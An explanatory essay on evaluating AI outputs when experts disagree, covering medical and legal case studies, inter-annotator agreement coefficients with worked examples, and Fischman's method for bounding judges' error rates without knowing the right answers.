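# Verifying AI outputs when experts disagree about the right answer

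## Why experts disagree and what that does to a test

Verifying an AI system's output means checking whether it is correct. In some fields a machine can do this, as when code is checked by running tests. In medicine, law and history, testers usually compare the system's answer with an expert's. Qualified experts in these fields often disagree, so the verdict on the system can depend on which expert the tester asked.

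In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies that four language models had written to invented users with mental-health problems. One of the eight criteria, scored from 1 to 5, was how clearly the reply set out the limits of an AI system's role and advised professional help where the user needed it. Psychiatrist A gave 170 of the replies a 4, and Psychiatrist C gave 163 of those 170 a 2. If a developer set the pass mark at 3, those 163 replies would pass under A's ratings and fail under C's. C later explained that a reply earned high marks only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional, while A was content if it did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues regard both standards as defensible within psychiatry.

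The *ground truth* is the answer that a tester treats as correct when training or testing a model. It is usually a *reference answer*, which is a recorded answer or label, generally an expert's, that stands in for the truth. C's 2 and A's 4 are both reference answers. A question is *contested* when qualified experts with the same materials answer it differently. It is *indeterminate* when the standards of the field do not require a single answer. A contested question need not be indeterminate, since two radiologists may disagree about a lump when a biopsy would settle the question.

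### Slips, gaps and open standards

Sometimes an expert makes a mistake. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite an experiment in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsy on two occasions. On cases of atypia, where cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous, they agreed with themselves only 53% of the time. The tissue had not changed, so when a pathologist gave two different diagnoses, at least one was wrong, though "mistake" may be a harsh word for a borderline judgment that could go either way. The remedy is to collect repeated judgments. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, a Google DeepMind study of skin diagnosis, observe that more annotators, better training or a better labeling tool can all reduce this kind of uncertainty, but are usually very expensive.

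Collecting more opinions does not supply missing information. A dermatologist who labels a photograph cannot ask the patient how long the rash has been there, or order a test. Ten dermatologists with the same photograph lack the same facts, and Stutz and colleagues think the resulting uncertainty is generally irresolvable, even if the doctors meet to agree on one answer. Another photograph, a case history, or a more clearly worded question would help.

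Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much such gaps matter using HealthBench, a large test of medical AI in which physicians judge whether a model's reply meets a stated criterion. The graders, usually two physicians per case, disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. For 8,526 of those cases, physicians in a separate exercise had recorded what sort of uncertainty the user's request contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of the cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous. They disagreed on 13.4% of the cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for requests with no uncertainty.

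The physicians disagreed less over hard medical questions than one might expect, probably because they were grading a reply and not answering the question themselves. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply was right to call the question open. The type of uncertainty also accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Careless grading errors may account for much of the rest, but no physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much.

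Experts can also disagree because their field's standards leave a question open. Doctors who treat growth disorders estimate a child's "bone age" from an X-ray of the hand. They can match the whole hand against reference plates in the Greulich–Pyle atlas, or use the Tanner–Whitehouse method to grade individual bones and convert the scores into an age. Both methods give an age in years, but *Discordance among skeletal maturity indicators* explains that they rest on different bones, rules and reference data. *Combined assisted bone age assessment and adult height prediction methods* compares three methods, each applied with the help of AI software, on X-rays of Chinese girls with early puberty. In the oldest group, which had 118 X-rays, the average bone age was 11.8 years by the RUS–CHN method, 12.7 by Tanner–Whitehouse and 13.2 by Greulich–Pyle.

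Carelessness does not explain a spread like that. In *Bone age assessment*, twelve specialists read 1,725 hand X-rays and agreed very closely as long as they were all using the same method. Extra readers would only make each of the rival figures more precise. The tester has to name the method in the question, or else accept any answer that a recognized method supports. (Whether one right answer nonetheless lies hidden behind such questions is a matter on which philosophers differ.)

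Real disagreements often have more than one cause, and the psychiatrists' does too. Jafari and colleagues treat it as a conflict of clinical values that no better measurement could remove, but it also came partly from their rubric, the list of criteria the psychiatrists graded against. The rubric describes a 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 as a reply that clearly states its role and recommends professional care when warranted. A reply that never mentions being an AI, prescribes nothing and sends the user to a doctor fits neither description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral.

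Better wording would probably have brought their scores closer together, but whoever reworded the rubric would have had to decide whether an AI must always say that it is an AI, which is what A and C dispute. Averaging the scores doesn't solve this, because the average of a 4 and a 2 is a 3, which the rubric describes as a partial disclaimer with mildly over-directive advice, and neither psychiatrist holds that opinion of the reply.

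With only two or three labels per case, a tester may be unable to tell why experts disagree. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that two board-certified radiologists checked the labels on 120 images from a public collection of chest X-rays. On 24 of them, one radiologist accepted the label and the other rejected it. In 19 of those 24 cases, the radiologist who rejected the label either saw nothing wrong in the image or could not make out the disease. That radiologist may have missed a faint sign, the other may have deferred too readily to the label, or the image may have been too poor to support any diagnosis. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, but a tester cannot tell which one applies from the number of disagreements alone.

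### Five AI tools in a radiology department

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how a group of doctors ran into these difficulties while deciding which AI tools to adopt. From January to November 2019, the researchers observed the diagnostic radiology department of a major American hospital, which they call Urbanside. They followed 23 managers, most of whom also read scans daily or weekly. They sat in on 31 evaluation meetings, held 22 interviews and reviewed more than 150 articles on diagnostic AI. Five image-reading tools went through a full evaluation in that time.

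All five had impressive figures, usually for the AUC, or area under the curve, which runs from 0 to 1. The AUC is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The reference answers determine which cases count as diseased, so a high AUC means close agreement with those answers, whatever they are.

| Tool | Reported score | Developers' reference answer | Reference answer in the hospital's pilot |
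|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumor outlining | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three tumor regions (a measure similar to AUC) | Outlines by one of four experts, revised and approved by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three pediatric radiologists | Average of two pediatric radiologists |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 disease categories, 0.85 for another | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
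| Mammogram reading | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | One radiologist's reading for most cases |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis at one-year follow-up | One radiologist's reading for most cases |

For three of the tools, then, the reported score measured agreement with radiologists' opinions. The reference answers for the two breast tools were more reliable because they came from biopsies, which examine the tissue itself. This is less certain for the mammogram tool, because Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, describe what appears to be the same tool and trace its reference answers to a panel of radiologists who each looked at a single mammogram. In both accounts, the managers were shocked that the radiologists in the developers' study had worked without the patient's earlier images. The developers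 wanted a fair comparison in which the radiologists and the tool saw the same thing, but in ordinary practice a radiologist who skipped the earlier images would be committing malpractice.

None of the tools met expectations in Urbanside's own pilots. One manager complained that the tumor tool's outline included "half the scalp". To find out why, the managers compared what the labels recorded with what radiologists do in practice. A radiologist who suspects breast cancer compares images over several years, weighs age and family history, examines the patient, and orders another scan if the picture is unclear. The ultrasound tool had only two cropped images. Lebovitz and colleagues call the recorded diagnosis the expert's "know-what" and the working practice behind it "know-how", and they argue that tools trained and tested on labels capture only the know-what.

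The managers then began to question the labels they had made themselves, which they had not planned to do. When they projected one of their own tumor outlines on a screen, they found patchy areas at its center and argued at length about how each of them would have drawn it. Neuroradiology has several standards for outlining a tumor, and they give different results. On bone age, one manager admitted, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are."

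The study gives no scores for the pilots, so a reader cannot tell how much of the tools' failure came from the tools and how much from the reference answers. Some of it clearly came from the tools, because no standard for outlining tumors includes the scalp. Some may have come from the images, since the tumor tool's developers had used cleaner, research-grade scans. The hospital tested the breast tools against one radiologist's reading, a weaker reference than the biopsy results the developers had used. A manager reported many cases in which the model was wrong and many in which the radiologist was.

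The managers took three tools further and remained unsure about the two breast tools. The three included the bone age and tumor tools, even though medicine has no outside check for either. The managers reasoned that their existing methods for these tasks were so poor that even a flawed tool might improve on them. They were comfortable with the chest tool because it only moved urgent X-rays up the queue, and a radiologist would still read every one.

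### When the model is as good as the expert

Faulty reference answers matter little when a model is much worse than the experts, because most mismatches are the model's errors. As the model improves, a larger share of the mismatches come from errors in the reference. Suppose every question has a correct yes-or-no answer, the reference answers are wrong 10% of the time, and the model's errors are unrelated to the experts'. A model that is wrong on 40% of questions will differ from the reference on 42% of them, and the reference will be wrong in about one in seven of those mismatches. A model that is wrong on only 5% will differ from the reference on 14% of questions, and the reference will be wrong in about two-thirds of those. A perfect model would score 90%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that where the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may do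 no better on the test than someone labeling at random, so matching the expert's score there proves little.

That arithmetic assumed a correct answer to every question. Without that assumption, a mismatch may not be an error. A tool that applied the Greulich–Pyle atlas faultlessly to the older girls' X-rays would differ from a RUS–CHN reference by 1.4 years on average. The same difficulty arises in HealthBench, where the grader is a language model. Borgohain and Mariathas note that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, and that a single recorded answer does not distinguish cases where a model was wrong from cases where it sided with the minority physician. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) accepts that a score of 94% against contested labels is a real result, but the score does not mean that the model is right about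 the patient 94% of the time. According to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025), forcing one label onto each case favors models that match that label over models that report a realistic degree of doubt. A hospital that chose by score alone could therefore end up with the more overconfident of two tools.

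## Measuring how far experts agree

A tester can measure how contested a set of reference answers is by having several experts label the same items independently and counting how often their labels match. Researchers call this *inter-annotator agreement*. Its simplest form is raw agreement, the share of items that two experts label the same way. In an example from *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, by the statistician Kilem Gwet, 223 psychiatric patients each had a routine clinical diagnosis and a second one that followed strict research criteria. The two diagnoses matched for 131 patients, or 58.7%.

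Some of those matches may have been luck. There were only four diagnostic categories, so even two unrelated diagnoses would sometimes coincide. Statisticians therefore use coefficients that discount the agreement expected by chance, and most of these have the same form:

coefficient = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most there could have been. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative number means less. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate pₑ, and statisticians still argue about which estimate is right.

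### How each coefficient treats chance

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort the same items into categories. Its chance term assumes that each rater assigns labels at their own usual rates without looking at the item. If the first says yes to a share p₁ of the items and the second to a share p₂, they would agree by chance on p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of them. With four categories, the chance term is the sum of four such products. For the psychiatric patients it is 0.27, which makes kappa 0.43. Gwet objects that this sum is a probability of agreement only if the two ratings are independent. Competent experts' ratings are not independent, because both experts are responding to the same patient.

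Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. For each item, it takes the share of pairs of raters who agree. If n raters label an item and nⱼ of them choose category j, that share is Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]. When four doctors out of five say yes, for example, it is 12/20, or 0.6. The average over all items is pₒ. For pₑ, Fleiss pooled everyone's labels and summed the squares of each category's share. For yes-or-no labels this gives p² + (1 − p)², where p is the pooled share of yes. This calculation treats all raters as equally inclined to choose each category. Every item must have the same number of labels, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures.

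Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The tester decides how much each kind of mismatch counts. For unordered categories, every mismatch counts as 1. On a five-point scale, the tester can square the distance, so that a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, which suits large projects where no expert sees every item. Gwet's formulas show that alpha is closer to Fleiss' kappa than to Cohen's, since it pools the raters' labels and adds a small correction that shrinks as the number of items grows. This contradicts James, who describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters label everything.

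Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, has a chance term of 2p(1 − p) for yes-or-no labels. This term assumes that raters agree by luck only when at least one of them is guessing, and that a lopsided set of labels indicates little guessing. AC1 is for categories and works with two or more raters. AC2, the version for ordered scales, gives partial credit for near misses, as weighted Cohen's kappa does. With the quadratic weights that *PrivDev* (2026) sets out, scores one point apart on a five-point scale earn 94% of the credit for an exact match.

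### Two sets of labels with 94% agreement

Suppose two experts answer yes or no to 100 items. In table A, both say yes on 93 items and no on 1, only the first says yes on 3, and only the second says yes on 3. In table B, both say yes on 47 items and no on 47, and the remaining six are again split three and three.

| Measure | Chance agreement (yes/no labels) | Data it suits | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
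| Raw agreement | Ignored | Any categories, as a first look | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | Two raters, categories | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Fleiss' kappa | p² + (1 − p)² | Same number of raters for each item, categories | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa | Any number of raters, missing labels, categories or scales | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | Two or more raters, categories | 0.94 | 0.88 |

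In table A each expert says yes to 96 items. Chance agreement is therefore 0.96² + 0.04², or 0.9232, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or 0.22. In table B each expert says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.44/0.5, or 0.88. Each table has six disagreements, but chance alone would produce about eight in table A and fifty in table B. The experts therefore agree only slightly more often than chance would predict in table A, and much more often in table B. Statisticians call this the *prevalence paradox*. When one answer is far more common than the other, kappa can be low even though the experts nearly always agree.

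AC1 moves the other way. Its chance term in table A is 2 × 0.96 × 0.04, or 0.0768, which equals the chance disagreement in kappa's formula. AC1 is (0.94 − 0.0768) / 0.9232, or 0.94.

The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which items deserve a no, although researchers often describe it as an artifact. The first expert in table A says no to four items, and the second agrees about only one of them. If the labels are meant to pick out rare cases, such as dangerous medical advice, these two experts are not much help, and neither the 94% agreement nor AC1 shows this. Two people who never looked at the items and each said yes at random 96% of the time would, on average, get an AC1 of about 0.92 and a kappa of about zero.

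However, kappa in table A depends on a handful of items. If both experts had said yes to the one item they both marked no, kappa would be −0.03. If the second expert had agreed with the first on one more no, it would be 0.42. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa did. It also cites a warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is measured and does not repair the original estimate. Both points are sound, and when labels are this lopsided, the table's four counts are more informative than any coefficient.

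### The paradox in recent studies

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 assess free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The correct analysis has four steps, including asking whether the interference with speech was lawful and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students, who could see the Court's own assessment, marked whether each step appeared in the model's answer. They were unanimous on 229 of 240 steps, and pairs of students agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.14.

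Raina and colleagues say the figure is low because each step almost always occurs. Their numbers imply that only 13 of the 720 marks were "absent", and that the three students never all marked the same step absent. The labels are good evidence that GPT-5.4 usually goes through the four steps, but almost no evidence that the students could reliably spot a missing one. The students also scored each step's thoroughness from 1 to 5. Their scores were within a point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha was 0.09, again because most scores were near the top of the scale.

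In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 medical consultations from HealthBench to the Japanese health system. One specialist revised the grading criteria for each consultation, and two other physicians then checked them. The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 93.7% of the 1,020 criteria, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was close to zero. At least one reviewer objected to 65 of the criteria, and the published counts imply that both objected to at most three of these.

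Hisada and colleagues take the 93.7% as a sign that the criteria were good, not as a measure of the reviewers' reliability. That seems reasonable, although when two reviewers' objections hardly overlap, a third reviewer would probably raise new ones. The same physicians also judged whether a model's replies met the criteria. They agreed on only 75.6% of 911 items, but kappa was higher than in the first task, at 0.51, because "met" and "not met" were about equally common. The two tasks therefore rank in opposite orders by raw agreement and by kappa.

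Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, chose AC2 to avoid the paradox. They used a language model to extract the legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments and summarize each one. Two experts with doctorates in tax law then scored 28 of the extracted issues on nine five-point scales. AC2 was at least 0.93 on every scale. In an appendix, the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which was −0.11 for the form of the summaries, even though the experts gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point.

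The average scores imply that one expert gave a 4 to four of the summaries and the other gave a 4 to two. Each gave the rest a 5, and no summary got a 4 from both. AC2 is high because the experts agreed that the summaries were well written, and kappa is negative because they disagreed about which ones fell slightly short.

An AC2 of 0.93 is also less impressive than it looks, because the coefficient can hardly be low with scores like these. If one expert had always given a 4 and the other always a 5, they would never have agreed, yet the AC2 would still have been about 0.88.

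The experts disagreed more before any scoring, when they identified the legal issues. In the same 20 judgments, one expert found 47 issues and the other found 37 of those. Kappa does not apply here because nobody can count the issues that both experts left out. Piccioli and colleagues instead used the F1 score, which combines the share of each expert's issues that the other also found, and got 88%.

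### Thresholds

Researchers often judge labels by the size of an agreement coefficient. The best-known scale for kappa comes from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. They called values of zero or less poor agreement, values above zero and up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses similar cutoffs, describing a kappa above 0.6 as generally acceptable and one above 0.8 as strong.

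Krippendorff's rule for alpha comes from content analysis, in which researchers sort texts and broadcasts into categories. The rule requires an alpha of at least 0.80, but allows tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. These figures are conventions too, and Krippendorff advised setting the standard according to how serious a wrong conclusion would be.

On the Landis–Koch scale, table A shows "fair" agreement and table B "almost perfect" agreement, though the experts disagree on six items in each. Changing one expert's answer to a single item in table A can raise its agreement to "moderate". The label also depends on the coefficient. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder by several pairs of clinicians. For one pair, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757, so their agreement was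 "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the scale for AC1.

The verdict can also depend on whether the tester is assessing one expert's labels or a panel's. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which tests language models as graders, human annotators graded answers from 0 to 4. Alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, which fails Krippendorff's rule. The reliability of the panel's average grade was 0.802 on a related measure, which counts as good on another published scale. The analysis used the averages, so the second number was the relevant one. Sampling error can also make it unclear which band a score belongs in. When the annotators chose between two answers, kappa was 0.421 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.335 to 0.505, which spans "fair" and "moderate".

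A threshold does the most harm when a tester uses it to decide which labels to discard, because it removes the most contested questions first. The remaining questions give a cleaner score, but a hospital cannot learn from that score how the model handles cases on which its own doctors would disagree, which may be the cases where the hospital most wants help. A low coefficient may also mean only that the rubric needs rewriting. James cites a proposal by Wong and colleagues to drop universal cutoffs for complex or subjective tasks and instead judge a set of labels by repeating the labeling.

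### Agreement and correctness

Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong, and the bone-age specialists agreed closely only when they used the same method. Raina and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they had three language models grade GPT-5.4's answers. The models agreed with one another on thoroughness more than the law students did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33).

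Raina and colleagues conclude that the models grade consistently but follow their own pattern, and are no substitute for human graders. They may be right, but the students' average is an unreliable standard. When three people barely agree on which answers are better, even an excellent grader would not match their average closely.

Agreement between experts is also a misleading benchmark for a model. In JHealthBench-L, the best automated grader matched the final reference answers with an F1 score of 0.851. The two sets of physicians' labels scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same answers, though they had an advantage because the answers were based on those labels. Pairs of physicians matched each other at only 0.756, but comparing the grader's score with that figure would be unfair to the physicians, because a mistake by either physician in a pair can cause a mismatch.

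The coefficients also don't explain why experts disagree. Kappa for table B would still be 0.88 if the first expert had said yes and the second no on all six disputed items. Three splits in each direction look like slips or close calls, whereas six in the same direction suggest that the first expert has a lower threshold for saying yes. A tester can see the difference in the full table of answers, and can learn more by having the experts label some items twice or asking for their reasons. The psychiatrists' scores in the first section were one-sided in this way, but Jafari and colleagues still needed C's explanation to learn what standard C was applying.

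## What can be known about error without knowing the right answer

Nobody can calculate how often experts are wrong without knowing the right answers, but their disagreements rule out some error rates. If two doctors give opposite answers to a question that has one right answer, one of them is wrong, and anyone can see this without medical knowledge. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, the legal scholar Joshua Fischman (2014) used this observation to build a method for studying courts. The method shows how much anyone can learn about judges' mistakes from their decisions without first settling what the law required.

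### Inconsistency, indeterminacy and error

Fischman defines three rates. Inconsistency is the chance that two randomly chosen judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the law does not require a single result. Error is the share of cases in which a judge's decision conflicts with the result that the law requires. A judge cannot be wrong about an indeterminate case, so whenever two judges disagree, either the case is indeterminate or one of them made an error.

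Philosophers of law disagree about how many legal cases have no single right answer. Ronald Dworkin thought that even hard cases have right answers, a thesis that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dworkin, Ronald (1931–2013)* (1998) calls highly controversial. When the rules give no clear answer, Dworkin's judge turns to legal principles, such as the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

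H. L. A. Hart thought legal rules have a clear core, which settles most cases, and an open fringe. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly applies to a car, but it may not settle whether a child can bring a motorized toy car. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Hart*, Hart's view is that judges use discretion and make law in such cases.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, took a more skeptical view in 1897, when he described the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". If the law is only that, no separate standard exists by which a court's decision could be wrong.

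Fischman's method can be used with any of these views. The reader supplies a figure for indeterminacy, which would be zero for Dworkin and fairly low for Hart, and the method gives the lowest error rate that fits the judges' decisions. The calculation is the same whether an indeterminate case has no right answer or has one that nobody can know.

### What two judges' decision rates reveal

In many courts a single judge decides each case, so nobody sees how another judge would have decided it. If the court assigns cases at random, however, each judge's rate of positive decisions, such as rulings for the plaintiff, is a fair estimate of what that judge's rate would have been across the whole caseload.

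Suppose one judge says yes in a share p of cases, another says yes in a share q, and both say yes in a share x. Only the first says yes in p − x of the cases and only the second in q − x, so they disagree in p + q − 2x. The overlap x cannot be larger than the smaller of p and q, so they must disagree in at least |p − q| of the cases. The overlap also cannot be less than zero or less than p + q − 1, so they can disagree in at most p + q or 2 − p − q of the cases, whichever is smaller.

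Fischman illustrates these bounds with Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who voted on the same US Supreme Court cases. In the 2000–2009 terms, Thomas voted in the liberal direction in 29% of cases and Ginsburg in 62%. If both did so in x% of cases, they disagreed in (91 − 2x)%. Since x must be between 0 and 29, their disagreement rate had to be between 33% and 91%. The actual rate was 41%. Ginsburg cast a liberal vote and Thomas did not in 37% of cases, and the reverse happened in 4%. The rate is near the bottom of the range because Thomas seldom cast a liberal vote unless Ginsburg did too.

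For unfamiliar judges, the rates at which they side with plaintiffs may be the only information available. Equal rates are especially uninformative. Two judges who each side with plaintiffs half the time might agree on every case or on none, or they might both be flipping coins.

More data can narrow the range. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) studied Canada's Federal Court, where a rejected refugee claimant must persuade one judge to approve a hearing and then win that hearing, usually before another judge. If two judges approve the same share of claimants for a hearing, the one whose claimants win more often is probably better at identifying strong claims. Norris estimated that two judges with equal approval rates would disagree on 13.2% of claimants, and that each would reject 57.6% of the claimants the other approved. Those figures imply an approval rate of about 11%. Based on the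 approval rates alone, the judges could disagree on anywhere from zero to about 23% of claimants.

Norris also found that judges became more consistent with experience, especially in their first year. This suggests that some of the disagreement was error, although new judges may instead have picked up their colleagues' habits.

### The trade-off between indeterminacy and error

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on error. Suppose the law requires a yes in a share r of cases, leaves a share u open, and requires a no in the rest. A judge who is never wrong says yes in all the cases that require it and perhaps in some of the open ones, so the share of yes answers, p, must lie between r and r + u. If p is below r, the judge has wrongly said no in at least r − p of all cases, and if p is above r + u, the judge has wrongly said yes in at least p − (r + u).

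Because r is unknown, Fischman tries every possible value and keeps the one that makes the judges' average error smallest. The table shows Fischman's example of seven judges with equal caseloads. Each entry is the smallest share of cases that the judge could have decided wrongly.

| Judge's rate of positive decisions | No cases open | 25% of cases open | 50% of cases open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 15% | 0% |
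| 20% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Rates possible without error | 30% | 25% to 50% | 10% to 60% |

If no case is open, the average error is lowest when the law requires a yes in 30% of cases, which is the middle judge's rate. The seven judges' errors then total 90 percentage points, an average of 12.9. If a quarter of cases are open, a judge can have any rate from 25% to 50% without making an error. Three judges fall outside that range, by 15, 5 and 10 points, so the average error is 4.3 points. For no judge to be wrong, the range must run from the strictest judge's 10% to the most generous judge's 60%, so at least half the cases must be open.

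Fischman plots the minimum error rate for every level of indeterminacy and calls the result the *indeterminacy-error curve*. Combinations below the curve are impossible. The decision rates give no reason to prefer one combination above it to another, but they limit what each school of thought can claim. Dworkin's followers would have to concede that these judges get at least 12.9% of cases wrong. Skeptics who recognize no legal errors would have to concede that the law leaves at least half the cases open. A follower of Hart who thought the law left a quarter of cases open would have to accept an error rate of at least 4.3%.

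These are best-case figures. Average error is as low as 12.9% only if the middle judge is always right and all seven judges agree on which cases are stronger. With no cases open, the same decision rates are also compatible with an error rate of 87.1%, because reversing every right answer would turn each correct decision into an error and vice versa. Fischman thinks a rate this high is implausible in most courts, since the majority would have to be wrong every time, but says it could happen where the law is out of date or the legal system is unjust. The calculation includes only wrong results, so a judge who reaches the right result for a bad reason is not counted as making an error.

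### Asylum judges and appeals courts

Fischman applied the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York's immigration court in 2003. The court assigned most cases at random, and limiting the sample to one nationality and one type of claim helped make the judges' caseloads comparable. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, one granted asylum in 2% and another in 89%, and the rest were spread fairly evenly in between.

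According to the conference draft of the article, two randomly chosen judges would disagree on between 28.8% and 51.7% of the claims. If every claim had one right result, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If the law left 20% of the claims open, at least 10% were wrong. The error rate could be zero only if at least 84% of the claims were open. (That is slightly less than the gap between 2% and 89%, probably because Fischman corrects for chance variation in small caseloads.)

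"Error" here includes mistakes of fact, such as disbelieving an honest applicant, as well as mistakes of law. Fischman counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as negative decisions because applicants gave up more often when they were assigned a strict judge, and leaving those claims out would have hidden part of the disparity. The disparities continued after 2003. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* found that outcomes still depended heavily on the judge in 223,469 decisions by 492 judges between 2016 and 2021.

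How much of the disagreement between judges comes from error, and how much from indeterminate law, matters for reform. Better training and closer review on appeal should reduce errors. Where the law leaves a claim open, it is less obvious why an appeal judge's preference should replace the first judge's.

In a later article on how many cases are easy, Fischman extended the approach to appeals courts, assuming only that reasonable judges should not disagree in easy cases. Many judges say about 10% of cases are hard, whereas economic models predict that parties will settle the easy cases and leave mostly hard ones for the courts. In labor and environmental cases in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, the judges' votes were consistent with 90% of cases being easy and 1% of decisions being clear errors. In asylum appeals in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states,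 judges disagreed so widely that there must have been many hard cases, many clear errors, or both.

The D.C. result shows that the judges' claim could be true, but the votes would also be consistent with a larger share of hard cases. A hard case, in this sense, may still have a right answer.

### When experts label the same items

People who test AI systems are usually better placed than someone studying single-judge courts. Several experts label the same items, so the tester can count the disagreements directly. Suppose two experts answer a set of yes-or-no questions and each question has one right answer. Whenever they split, exactly one of them is wrong. If they split on 22.5% of the items, as HealthBench's physicians did, at least half that share, or 11.25%, of all their labels are wrong. (The figure for HealthBench itself would be slightly different, because some cases had more than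 two graders.)

More generally, if experts split on a share s of the items and a share u of the items are indeterminate, at least (s − u)/2 of the labels are wrong. This minimum assumes that the experts split on every indeterminate item. If 10% of items are indeterminate, it falls from 11.25% to 6.25%, and it reaches zero when there are enough indeterminate items to account for all the splits. In larger panels, an item with a right answer has at least as many wrong labels as there are experts in the minority, so at least one label is wrong in a 4–1 split and at least two in a 3–2 split.

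This bound depends on raw disagreement, with no correction for chance. Tables A and B in the previous section have six splits each, so at least 3% of the labels in each table must be wrong, even though their kappas are very different.

The bound does not show which expert made the mistakes. If two experts disagree on 22.5% of items, one might be right every time and the other wrong on all the disputed items, or they might share the errors equally. In either case, at least one of them is wrong on 11.25% of all items or more.

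In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) argues that any study whose answer key comes from disagreeing experts should report the highest accuracy those experts could have. One example is MT-Bench, in which graders choose the better of two chatbot replies or call a tie. Human experts agree on about 80% of these comparisons, so if each comparison has a right answer, at least 10% of the experts' choices are wrong.

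Even the totals of graders' answers can put a limit on their accuracy. Corrada-Emmanuel took 25 of the comparisons and counted how often two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators, had chosen the first reply, the second reply or a tie. Those counts were enough to prove that, whatever the right answers were, at least one grader was no more than 46% accurate on at least one of the three kinds of answer.

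### Adding a model as another judge

Fischman wrote about human judges, but the arithmetic would be the same if one of them were an AI model. The rest of this discussion is an inference from the framework, not a result Fischman reported.

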